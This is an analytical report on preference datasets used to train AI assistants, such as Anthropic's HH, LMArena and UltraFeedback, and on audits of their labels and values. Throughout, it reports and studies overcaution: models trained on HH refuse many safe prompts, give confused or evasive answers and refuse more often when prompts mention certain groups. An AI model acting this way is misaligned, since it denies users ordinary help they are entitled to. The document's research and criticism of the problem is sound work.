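Relative labels can still be useful for training. If a reward model learned from thousands of such pairs that less cooperation with a crime is better, it might well score a firm refusal above both of the detective's answers, neither of which was a refusal. But if confused answers regularly beat toxic ones, a model can also learn from the same data to do well simply by giving confused answers.

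Anthropic's researchers had already noticed much of this. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the harmless data "only tells models what *not* to do". They wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but it had few examples to learn from because workers kept picking the worse answer. Earlier in the project, many of their models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpful prompts partly fixed this. The audit mainly adds a measurement of how rare good answers were.

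Anthropic trained its models with reinforcement learning, using a preference model's scores as the reward, rather than training them to imitate the chosen answers. But a developer who starts with SFT on those answers also trains the model to reproduce the advice to the detective.

### Training three small models on HH

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect of the data by training GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They chose older models because these had not had extensive safety training, whose effects could be mistaken for those of HH. Each model had one pass of SFT on the chosen answers, then two of DPO.

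They repeated this with three versions of the dataset. The helpful-only version had 118,263 training examples, and the full version had 160,800. The filtered version left out every example whose prompt contained any of the 50 identity terms, which removed about 4% of the full dataset.

The main test was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that can sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I'm sorry".

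| Model | Prompts | Helpful only | Full | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1% refused | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe | 0.1% refused | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% refused | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% refused | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% refused | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% refused | 62.5% | 59.3% |

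Adding the harmless part made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, as intended, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand the question.

Such answers make the refusal rates hard to interpret. GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset, against 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. A phrase-matching program counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal, although that answer is not a response to danger. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore probably comes from the model learning to give confused answers, as the 44.5% figure for unhelpful chosen answers would suggest.

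Including the harmless part did reduce toxic text, however. In a separate test with toxic opening sentences, it cut the chance that GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 54% to 16%. The reduction was smaller for the other two models.

To compare demographic groups, the auditors took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, half of them safe, and rewrote each one with each of the 50 identity terms. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that used "young" and 20% of those that used "older". The differences broadly followed the imbalance in the dataset, and training on the filtered version lowered refusals for nearly every term.

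These gaps are striking, but the safe prompts all ask about some nonsensical form of discrimination against a real group, so the 92% doesn't measure how often the model would refuse an ordinary question about African American history. The comparison between groups is more informative because every group got the same templates.

The filtered version is weaker evidence that identity terms caused the refusals. For GPT-2 Large, filtering lowered refusals of safe prompts by about 11 percentage points, but it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts by 12. Filtering may have made the model less likely to refuse prompts in general. A version with the same number of examples removed at random would have helped separate these explanations.

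It is also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. Anthropic found that this kind of training reduces general ability in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, but not in larger ones. Its larger preference models were also better at handling helpfulness and harmlessness together. A modern assistant trained on HH might learn a much weaker link between "Muslim" and refusal, or none. However, Chehbouni and colleagues cite their earlier finding that safety training in Meta's Llama 2 reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. Llama 2's developers used far more than HH, though, so that finding doesn't show that HH was responsible.

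### How other researchers used HH

The auditors also surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety. In the auditors' list, only 16 used the dataset itself. Eight of these used it for safety work, and the other eight used it to benchmark new training algorithms, without focusing on what the answers said. The rest cited the 2022 paper as background. This is less surprising than the auditors suggest, because that paper also gave an influential description of a training method.

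More worryingly, the auditors found that the literature tends to treat the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. About half the papers mentioned this trade-off. Bai and colleagues had attributed it partly to how they collected their data. Refusing to explain how to end a contract makes a model less helpful without making it safer, unlike refusing to explain how to kill someone. Bai and colleagues also expected some of the tension to be real, so better data would probably reduce it without removing it.

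### Should Anthropic have defined harm?

Bai and colleagues deliberately left harm undefined. They wanted to test whether their training techniques worked, and did not think researchers alone should decide how an assistant should behave. They also expected a large, varied dataset built on many people's intuitions to be about as cost-effective as a smaller one with careful checks. They suggested that, in the longer term, an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a public preference dataset.

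Chehbouni and colleagues reply that vagueness causes problems too. Leaked addresses, theft and Islamophobia were put under a single label, although they need different remedies. They argue that a model that won't respond to the word "killing" is annoying at worst, while one that won't discuss certain groups can worsen existing inequalities. They would prefer developers to handle each kind of harm separately, with people who know the subject.

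The auditors' case is strong on the prompts but weaker on the answers. A short list of harms would probably have kept out the alphabet soup prompt. But a definition of harm wouldn't have helped the worker who was talking to the supposed detective, because the model had offered two bad answers and the instructions were to pick the worse one. Better answers would have required a better model, or an option for workers to write their own. Anthropic later let some workers edit an answer, but only while collecting the last batch of data, which included no red teaming.

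Clearer instructions can still make a difference. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper from Anthropic, the researchers concluded that their earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. They told crowdworkers comparing finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Under this instruction, the model trained on both parts of the data had a smaller lead in harmlessness over the one trained only to be helpful.

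## Can the values in a dataset be labelled and counted?

People can label the values in a dataset and, with practice, agree on most of the labels. The totals are harder to interpret because they depend on the list of values and the rule for applying it. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted the values in the HH dataset and two others into seven groups, and concluded that the datasets contain plenty of information and too little justice, empathy and well-being. The claim about information is better supported than the claim about the other three.

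### Seven groups of values from nine journals

To build its list, the Purdue University team searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. They removed duplicates, articles they couldn't open, items that weren't research, and 1,623 articles they judged irrelevant to the values in AI systems, which left 120. They labelled each remaining article with one main value and merged similar values into seven groups.

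Five members of the team then labelled 6,501 randomly chosen HH examples, giving each one a single value.

| Value group | Example from HH | Share of the 6,501 |
|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | A user asks where to get a flu vaccination | 36.96% |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | A user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel | 30.75% |
| Duty/Accountability | The assistant advises against robbing a dentist | 9.52% |
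| Civility/Tolerance | The assistant deflects a slur about Latinos | 7.61% |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | A user with anxiety wants to feel more comfortable around people | 6.09% |
| Well-being/Peace | A user asks for the fastest way to lose ten pounds | 5.94% |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | The assistant tells a user that hurting dogs is illegal | 3.12% |

Information Seeking is for information that someone wants to use straight away, and Wisdom/Knowledge is for learning that has no immediate use.

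Before the main round, all five labelled the same 200 examples. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for any number of labellers:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is on the same scale as kappa, and the team's alpha was 0.85. If the 200 examples had the same mix of values as the full sample, two people labelling at random in those proportions would disagree about 75% of the time. That alpha would then mean a typical pair of labellers disagreed on about 11% of the examples.

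That is good agreement for a vague subject, but it came after several rounds of discussion and practice. It shows that people who have learned this list together can apply it consistently. People who haven't might apply it differently, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show that it was the right list.

To label the rest, the team trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for sorting text, on 80% of the hand-labelled examples. It got about 80% of labels right in testing. The team then ran it on all of HH, on WebGPT Comparisons, and on a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4. When they checked 500 of its outputs by hand, they agreed with 84%.

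| Value group | HH chosen | HH rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| The other four groups together | 32.69% | 32.71% | 16.12% | 6.82% |

Obi and colleagues read these figures as a shortage of prosocial and civic values. They worry that models trained on such data will handle ethical questions badly, especially in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. They add that the variety and quality of the examples matter as well as the number. In their documentation, they ask users to treat the labels as indicative rather than absolute.

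A small share of a large dataset can still be many examples. In HH, 1.76% is about 3,000 pairs, whereas 0.04% of WebGPT is about eight. In PALMS, fine-tuning on 80 examples noticeably changed GPT-3's answers on sensitive subjects, so 3,000 pairs about justice aren't obviously too few.

### Chosen and rejected answers get the same labels

HH's chosen and rejected answers receive these labels at nearly the same rates. The gap is 0.13 percentage points for Wisdom/Knowledge, 0.11 for Information Seeking, and zero for Justice. If the labels captured what the crowdworkers preferred, the two sets of answers should differ more on at least one value.

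The method makes some of this almost inevitable. Both answers in an HH pair follow the same conversation, and the classifier's input included that conversation before each answer. The team cut each input off at 128 tokens. Suppose a user's messages are 20 tokens each and the assistant's answers are 85, the average for chosen answers in the helpful part. The assistant's second answer would then start at token 126, and the classifier would get only its first three tokens. In longer conversations, it would get none of the answer that the crowdworker was judging. The chosen and rejected texts would then be identical up to the cut and would get the same labels.

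Even when the whole answer fits, the label seems to depend on the question. In one conversation the team labelled Justice, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant only asks whether they are sure. In another, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests redefining "woman" and using the word "Wombo". The team called this unethical and gave it as an example of Civility/Tolerance. The label means that the conversation concerned tolerance, so an answer that mocks women counts the same as one that defends them.

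The 1.76% therefore measures how often justice comes up, not how often answers support it. Adding thousands of conversations about slavery with terrible answers would raise the figure and probably make the model worse. Labellers of other kinds of text have dealt with this by also recording whether the text supports or opposes a value. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes earlier research on Reddit that did this and found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in a forum for vegans.

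The method would give nearly equal totals whether or not the crowdworkers were indifferent to values, so equal totals don't show that they were. The labels are more useful as a rough topic count, which shows that few HH conversations are mainly about rights and many are requests for information.

### Is seeking information a value?

Someone who asks where to get a flu vaccination wants to find a clinic, but calling that purpose a value in the dataset is a stretch. Under the definition from *Values in the Wild*, only answers to subjective questions can express values, so the example about the branches of the military would have none.

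The seven groups don't include "none", however, so every factual question has to be put in one of them. Most seem to go into the two information groups, which lowers the share of every other group. Excluding those two groups leaves 2,099 of the hand-labelled examples, and raises Justice from 3.1% to 9.7% and Duty/Accountability from 9.5% to 29.5%. Justice is still the smallest group, but the contrast is much less dramatic.

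The list of values is based on philosophy journals, which probably adds to the impression that chatbot data is short of justice. The team cites 33 articles for Justice but seven for Information Seeking, at least four of which are about utilitarian or consequentialist ethics, theories that judge actions by their results. Philosophers write a great deal about justice and very little about practical questions, such as where to find a clinic. People talking to a chatbot often ask those practical questions and rarely discuss justice.

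Huang and colleagues' study of real conversations gives some support to the team's finding. Even after they removed the mainly factual conversations, practical and epistemic values (those concerned with knowledge and reasoning) made up more than half of all the values they found in Claude's answers. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. These are better candidates for values than the user's wish to know something, because they describe how an answer treats the user. But they come from a finished model's answers, and a fine-tuning dataset could have a different mix.

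### Errors from the classifier

The classifier was much worse at some values than others. The team scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of examples given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of deserving examples that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.629 on Empathy/Helpfulness, 0.649 on Well-being/Peace, and above 0.8 on the other five groups. Obi and colleagues attribute the two low scores to a shortage of examples, but Justice had the highest score, 0.883, with only 203 hand-labelled examples, about half as many as either of the low-scoring groups. Overlap between groups seems a better explanation. The question about losing ten pounds is about well-being, but it is also a request for practical information, and the labeller could pick only one label.

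The classifier probably undercounts justice, the value whose scarcity is the audit's most striking result. The team found justice in 3.12% of a random sample of HH that it labelled by hand, but the classifier found it in only 1.76% of the whole dataset. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. The classifier's F1 score of 0.883 implies a recall of at least 79%, so it should have found justice in about 2.5% of the dataset or more. That score is based on only about 40 test examples, so it may be too high.

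The labels for WebGPT and Alpaca are even riskier to rely on, because the classifier was trained only on HH's chats. The 84% agreement is an overall figure for the 500 checked outputs, and if those were drawn at random, only about seven would have had the Justice label. With 16% of labels wrong overall, the difference between 0.04% and 0.17% means very little. For WebGPT, the team classified only the first of the two answers to each question, whether or not people had preferred it.

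People also struggle to give each example a single label. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people independently picked the most prominent of ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. They agreed on 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.582). But for 95% of the texts, at least one of them picked the label that two language models had already agreed on. Many of the disagreements were probably between two reasonable readings, and a single label can't record both.

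### One question, six lists

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* that there is no agreed list of values to use instead. They chose seven values for their own study of language models, including environmentalism, privacy and multiculturalism. None of the seven matches a group in *Value Imprint*. Several other lists could be used for a dataset audit.

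The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, listed in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) as power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Researchers have used the theory widely to compare people and cultures, so an auditor could compare a dataset with survey results. But it fits chatbots awkwardly. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) object that surveys based on the theory ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I enjoy the pleasures of life", which presume that the respondent has preferences about their own life. The theory also has no obvious place for clarity or accuracy.

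Moral foundations theory sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used it to test models and found that, relative to a human baseline, most put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Such a tilt would be hard to detect in a dataset using the *Value Imprint* list, because the list has no separate groups for loyalty, sanctity and tradition. The Purdue team acknowledges that its list is mainly Western.

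The ValuePrism dataset links everyday situations to relevant values, rights and duties. Each entry also has a stance and an explanation, which would help with the problem of direction. The entries are very specific, so *Labels have Human Values* (2026) used a language model to map them onto Schwartz's ten values and asked ten psychologists to check 3,000 of the mappings.

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* has an even longer list, with 3,307 values. Huang and colleagues organized them into four levels, with 266 clusters near the bottom and five at the top. The lower levels keep distinctions that a short list would lose, such as the one between a patient's autonomy and a team's. But Claude identified these values in its own answers, so values it rarely expresses could easily be missing.

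A developer's written principles can also supply the list of values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, including honest feedback on creative work, reticence about political opinions and avoiding unnecessary padding.

The flu vaccination example shows how much the list matters. The user asks for the closest place to get the vaccine. The assistant doesn't know where the user lives, but it names a clinic in Binghamton, New York, as the closest it could find. Researchers assigned the first label below. The others are plausible applications of each list.

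| List | Plausible label |
|---|---|
| *Value Imprint* | Information Seeking |
| Schwartz's basic values | Security, which includes health |
| Moral foundations | Care, or none |
| ValuePrism | Health, or a duty to protect others from infection |
| *Values in the Wild* | Helpfulness, or no label because the question is factual |
| Values from Anthropic's constitution | Acknowledging uncertainty, which the answer fails to do |

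Under the first list, this conversation is evidence that HH has plenty of information and not much concern for well-being, but under the second or fourth it is evidence of concern for health. Only the last list captures the fact that the answer is useless to almost everyone. Relabelling could easily change the overall finding, because Information Seeking is so large. If a quarter of its hand-labelled examples moved to Well-being/Peace, that group would grow from 5.9% to about 15%.

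All of these lists also depend on the labeller noticing a value in the text. Arunasalam and colleagues gave people and models a choice between a fruit basket from a chain store and one from a farmers' market that cost 11% more. Three-quarters of the people chose the farmers' market, while most of the models rarely did. An SFT example that simply picked the chain store might look like arithmetic, and a labeller could easily mark it as value-free.

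### Newer audits allow several values per answer

In May 2026, Arora and colleagues published an audit that avoids several of these problems. They pooled HH with three other preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer 2, and had a language model list every value it identified in each answer. For each of 15 selected values, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the value. Comparing totals alone can miss differences within pairs. For example, if fairness appears only in the chosen answer in 1,000 pairs and only in the rejected answer in another 1,000, the totals are equal even though 2,000 pairs differ.

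They also asked people to check 100 answers for each value. The last column below is the share of those answers in which at least one of three annotators recognised the value.

| Value | Only in the chosen answer | Only in the rejected answer | Share chosen | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | 47% | 38% |
| Honesty | 14,286 | 17,197 | 45% | 84% |
| Fairness | 6,286 | 6,132 | 51% | 69% |
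| Justice | 1,859 | 1,731 | 52% | 79% |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | 38% | 97% |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | 36% | 99% |

When only one answer in a pair expresses justice or fairness, that answer wins about half the time. Answers that express deception or violence lose more often.

Answers labelled as honest lose slightly more often than they win, possibly because of what the label covers. In the annotators' instructions, the example of honesty is text that mentions the assistant's limitations or capabilities. If the language model applied the label in a similar way, an answer in which the assistant admits it can't do something would count as honest, and people may have preferred the answer that did what they asked.

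Empathy is the most common of the 15 values here, although it was only the fifth most common of seven in the Purdue team's sample of HH. This is partly because an answer can now have several values, so one labelled with information can also be labelled with empathy. Arora and colleagues also left out practical and epistemic values, which were the most likely to outrank empathy. Empathy's count is also the least reliable of the 15. The annotators tended to notice it only when an answer went beyond the warmth they expect from any chatbot. In 46% of examples, there was no value that all three annotators picked.

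In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the two answers in each pair directly. For each of their 66 values, they asked a language model which answer followed the value better, with the option of saying neither. They counted a pair as relevant to a value if the probabilities the model gave to the two answers differed by at least 0.5. Of the 42,537 HH pairs they examined, 36,778 (86.5%) were relevant to at least one value. Across all six of their datasets, the share was 82.3%.

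In one audit, two-thirds of HH is mostly about information, and in another, nearly nine-tenths of it is value-relevant. These findings are compatible because two answers to a question about the military can differ in honesty, padding or caution even though *Value Imprint* would label both as Wisdom/Knowledge.

The 86.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because each pair has 66 chances to count. Suppose the language model wrongly saw a difference 3% of the time for each value, and these errors were independent. The share of pairs with at least one false difference would be

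1 − 0.97⁶⁶ ≈ 0.87

which is about the same as the reported result. Real errors wouldn't be independent, and many of the differences are surely genuine, but the total can't separate the two. The gaps may be more informative. Liu and colleagues wanted 4,000 separate pairs for each value and had to drop 17 of the 66 because the public datasets didn't contain enough suitable ones.

Rating scales are another alternative to a single label. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a model to score text from 1 to 6 on each of 19 values, taken from a more detailed version of Schwartz's list. The prompt instructs the model to ignore the names of values and rate only the text's recommendations and reasoning, so an answer can't score well on benevolence just by mentioning it. *Labels have Human Values* uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reserves the lowest score for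 text that opposes the value. On that scale, the "Wombo" answer would score 1 for tolerance instead of adding to the total for tolerance.

An auditor still has to choose a list, and Liu and colleagues offer an empirical way to compare lists. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how each model's behaviour changed on the others. They then checked whether the values that a list groups together had similar effects. On their scale, a random grouping scores 0 and each point is one standard deviation better than random. The grouping method from *Values in the Wild* scored 0.95. LitmusValues, a list of 16 categories that draws on Schwartz, scored 1.62, and a grouping that the researchers built from a model's internal activity scored 2.61. Values with similar descriptions can evidently have quite different effects in training, so an auditor who merges them to shorten a table may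 be adding together values that push a model in different directions.

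## What do choices between paired answers reveal?

A choice between two answers can reveal a preference only about something on which the answers differ. The audits in the previous section began with a list of values and looked for them in the data. Movva and colleagues instead began with the data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents data with a few active features, to find how paired answers differ (the measurable preferences). Then they checked which of those differences predicted which answer was chosen (the expressed preferences).

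If both answers to a bereaved user are always secular, for example, the labels can't show whether anyone wanted a religious one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, let an answer's score include a term β × t, where t is how traditional the answer is and β is how much labellers like that. The difference between the two scores then includes

β × (t of a − t of b)

which is zero for two equally secular answers, whatever β is. As far as this term goes, devout labellers and labellers who dislike religion would produce the same labels.

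Real datasets come close to this. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one leaned towards traditional values in only 15% of cases. If only one answer in such a set is traditional and a developer pairs two of the four at random, half of those pairs will include it, so only 7% or 8% of all pairs would carry any information about tradition. The models could write such answers, though. When the researchers asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%, although the instruction didn't mention religion or tradition.

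They also tested whether labels could make up for the missing answers. They kept the PRISM dataset's prompts and answers but replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge, which always picked the answer it rated closer to one value, such as tradition. This made the preference about as consistent as a dataset's could be. Models fine-tuned on these pairs barely moved towards the value, and beat the original model on it only about as often as chance. When the answers had been written to differ, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. The judge made mistakes and also did the final scoring, but this was true of every version of the dataset.

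### From two embeddings to 32 features

Movva and colleagues first removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. An embedding model turned each remaining answer into 1,536 numbers, and they subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's:

d = embedding of a − embedding of b

If both answers recommend hotels in Rome, most of the information about Rome in their embeddings should cancel out. The rest should reflect how the answers differ, perhaps that one suggests a palace and the other a hostel. The researchers left out the prompt because including it didn't consistently improve predictions of which answer was preferred.

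The list d is still unreadable, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on it. The autoencoder describes each d using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair, and then rebuilds d from them. With so few features, it does best when each one captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means answer a has more of the quality, a negative value means b does, and zero means the feature isn't active. Each dataset gets its own autoencoder. Training it requires no preference labels, so a developer could find out which preferences a set of answers can measure before paying anyone to choose between them.

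Thirty-two features is a small number, but the researchers found that adding more made the features repetitive and harder to interpret, and hardly improved predictions. A set this small can miss rare differences. Most of the features are active in at least 5% of pairs, so a contrast between religious and secular advice that came up in only one pair in a thousand probably wouldn't get its own feature, however strongly people felt about it.

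To name each feature, the researchers had GPT-5 look at five pairs with high values and describe what set the two answers apart. They did this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applied each description to 300 other pairs, recording which answer fitted it better, if either did. The researchers kept the description that correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant. They kept 160 of the 224 features across seven datasets.

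With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough to pass, so some feature names may fit loosely. In LMArena, the feature named "refuses user's request" is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model that searched the same dataset for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. At least four in ten of the pairs where the feature is active therefore contain no explicit refusal. The feature presumably also picks up evasive or half-hearted answers.

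The last step relates each feature to the labels:

Pr(a wins) = σ(α + β × z + γ × l)

Here z is the feature's value and l is the difference in word count. The equation includes length because people often favour longer answers, so every feature that goes with length would otherwise look popular. The researchers fit the equation for one feature at a time and convert β into the change in a's win rate from pairs where b has the quality to pairs where a has it, at the same difference in length. Since the order of the answers is random, a change of −31 percentage points means answers with the quality win about 34.5% of the time and answers without it about 65.5%.

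### How much do the features capture?

The researchers compared the features with a reward model trained on the same data. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that answer a won above a random pair that answer b won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the reward model averaged 0.766 and the features averaged 0.672. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, when that percentage is calculated for each dataset and then averaged, even though only about four were active per pair. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

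Results vary widely around the average, from 93% for LMArena to 30% for HH. On HH, the features miss most of what a reward model learns from the labels. Much of this loss occurs before the autoencoder is involved, because a predictor that used all 1,536 numbers achieved only about half of the reward model's gain. The difference between two embeddings doesn't record the other influences on those choices in a form that a simple predictor can use.

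A second check used 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment for which labellers had explained their choices. A language model judged whether any of the pair's four active features matched the explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. But a feature could count as a match even if it stated the opposite of the explanation. If a labeller wrote that they enjoyed the discussion of AI, for example, the feature "does not discuss AI" matched. The check supports the claim that the features concern things labellers noticed, but it doesn't test whether the method correctly distinguishes their likes from their dislikes.

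People's explanations are also an imperfect measure of what drives their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the ratings and reasons of 1,396 PRISM participants. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings, which were about 5.6 points out of 100 higher for each standard deviation of extra length. But participants' reasons followed how helpful or factual they had found the answer, and were only weakly related to its length or formatting. A labeller who calls an answer "informative" may accurately report their impression without knowing what produced it.

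### What labellers in seven datasets chose

The table gives one feature from each dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, the Reddit data consists of comments with upvotes as labels, and the Tülu 3 data is the preference mixture for one of the Tülu 3 models.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs in which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
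| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

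HH labellers and LMArena users seem to want opposite things, partly because their tasks differed. Anthropic asked HH's crowdworkers to identify the more harmful answer, while LMArena users vote on answers to their own requests, so a refusal disappoints the voter. Movva and colleagues found mostly appropriate refusals of toxic requests where the refusal feature was strongest, and users nearly always chose the other answer. Users also voted against answers that avoided sexual descriptions (−14), even after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

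HH's preference against helping with crime is weaker than one might expect, since a change of −14 means the answer that engages with the request still wins about 43% of the time. Loosely named features may account for some of this. HH disfavors answers that express uncertainty or deflect just as strongly, and that feature is active in 23% of pairs. This fits Arora and colleagues' result for honesty, and a model could learn from such labels to avoid admitting any doubt. Earlier research found that training on HH makes models more overconfident.

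PRISM participants disliked answers that declined to give an opinion on controversial topics, but they also disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8). They favoured neutral discussions of religion (+9) and substantive answers about abortion (+11). They seem to have wanted the assistant to engage with the subject without taking sides.

Labellers for Community Alignment and PRISM had the same instruction for conversations about values, but their choices can be used to measure quite different preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that was told to vary the values, so they differ in content, such as luxury against budget travel or optimism against criticism. An auditor will therefore learn little from PRISM about whether people prefer frugal advice, while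 Community Alignment is poorly suited to studying refusals.

The researchers' explanation for the figure on eco-friendly options is that people were mostly rejecting irrelevant advice, rather than sustainability itself. In one pair, the user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggests a classic black tuxedo, and the losing one says sustainability should come first and recommends renting or thrift shops. In another, a beginner who wants to build a website gets advice about its environmental impact. The explanation seems right, since about three-quarters of the labellers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But it may not be complete, because the size of the effect varied significantly with labellers' politics and country. In either case, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked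 about it.

These figures are averages, which can hide the preferences of a minority. In Community Alignment, the largest effect is a penalty for answering in paragraphs instead of lists (−48), but the researchers estimate that 18% of labellers prefer paragraphs.

### Mixing datasets and flipping votes

Each autoencoder produces its own features, so Movva and colleagues needed a common list to compare datasets. They picked some general features and, for 10,000 pairs per dataset, had a language model judge which answer showed each feature more. Flippant jokes raised win rates on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH. An informal tone was popular on LMArena but unpopular in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of any feature on the list. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's labellers didn't.

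Developers often combine preference datasets for training, and conflicts like these could cancel out or have unexpected effects. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of pairs from HH and LMArena in which one answer refuses and the other complies. If the estimates above are right, labellers preferred the refusal in about 57% of the HH pairs and 34.5% of the LMArena pairs, or about 46% overall. A reward model that couldn't tell the sources apart would learn to score refusals and compliant answers almost equally, even though the two groups of labellers had opposite preferences.

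However, a reward model may be able to tell them apart, because the prompts differ. HH's feature concerns violence and crime, whereas many of the LMArena examples involve sexual or grotesque fiction. A model trained on both might learn to refuse to help with a robbery but still write the fiction, and some developers would be happy with that. The researchers didn't train models on mixtures of the datasets, so their results show possible conflicts but not how training would resolve them.

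The researchers tested a way of changing what a model learns from a single dataset. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the chosen answer. They then trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the altered data. RewardBench 2 tests whether reward models pick the right answer, and guessing scores 25% on its safety part. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on that part, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. After 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2%. The paper's abstract reports this gain of about 37 percentage points as "+37%". Scores on the other parts, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

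It's a large effect from relatively few labels, although 46% is still a poor score and the test was of a reward model rather than a finished assistant. The original votes were probably records of what the users wanted rather than mistakes, and the researchers swapped the labels because they thought a model shouldn't learn those preferences. That may well be the right decision, but it is a value choice that anyone using the altered data should know about.

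The same swap changed LMArena's rankings, which are based on votes of this kind. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### UltraFeedback turns four scores into one verdict

UltraFeedback's labels came from a model instead of people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how developers prepare the dataset. The original has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 scored the answers. In the popular "binarized" version, the highest-scoring answer is labeled "chosen" and a random one of the other three is labeled "rejected".

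GPT-4 scored answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but the overall score hides any trade-off between them. An answer that does well on helpfulness and badly on honesty can get the same overall score as one that does the reverse. Safety isn't one of the four, so none of them counts directly against a dangerous answer that is helpful, truthful and does exactly what the user asked.

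*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random pairs with three scorers to test whether the verdicts reflect a general idea of quality. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with UltraFeedback's choice on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. The third, trained to judge safety, agreed on only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below the 50% expected by chance. The study interprets this as a sign that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety.

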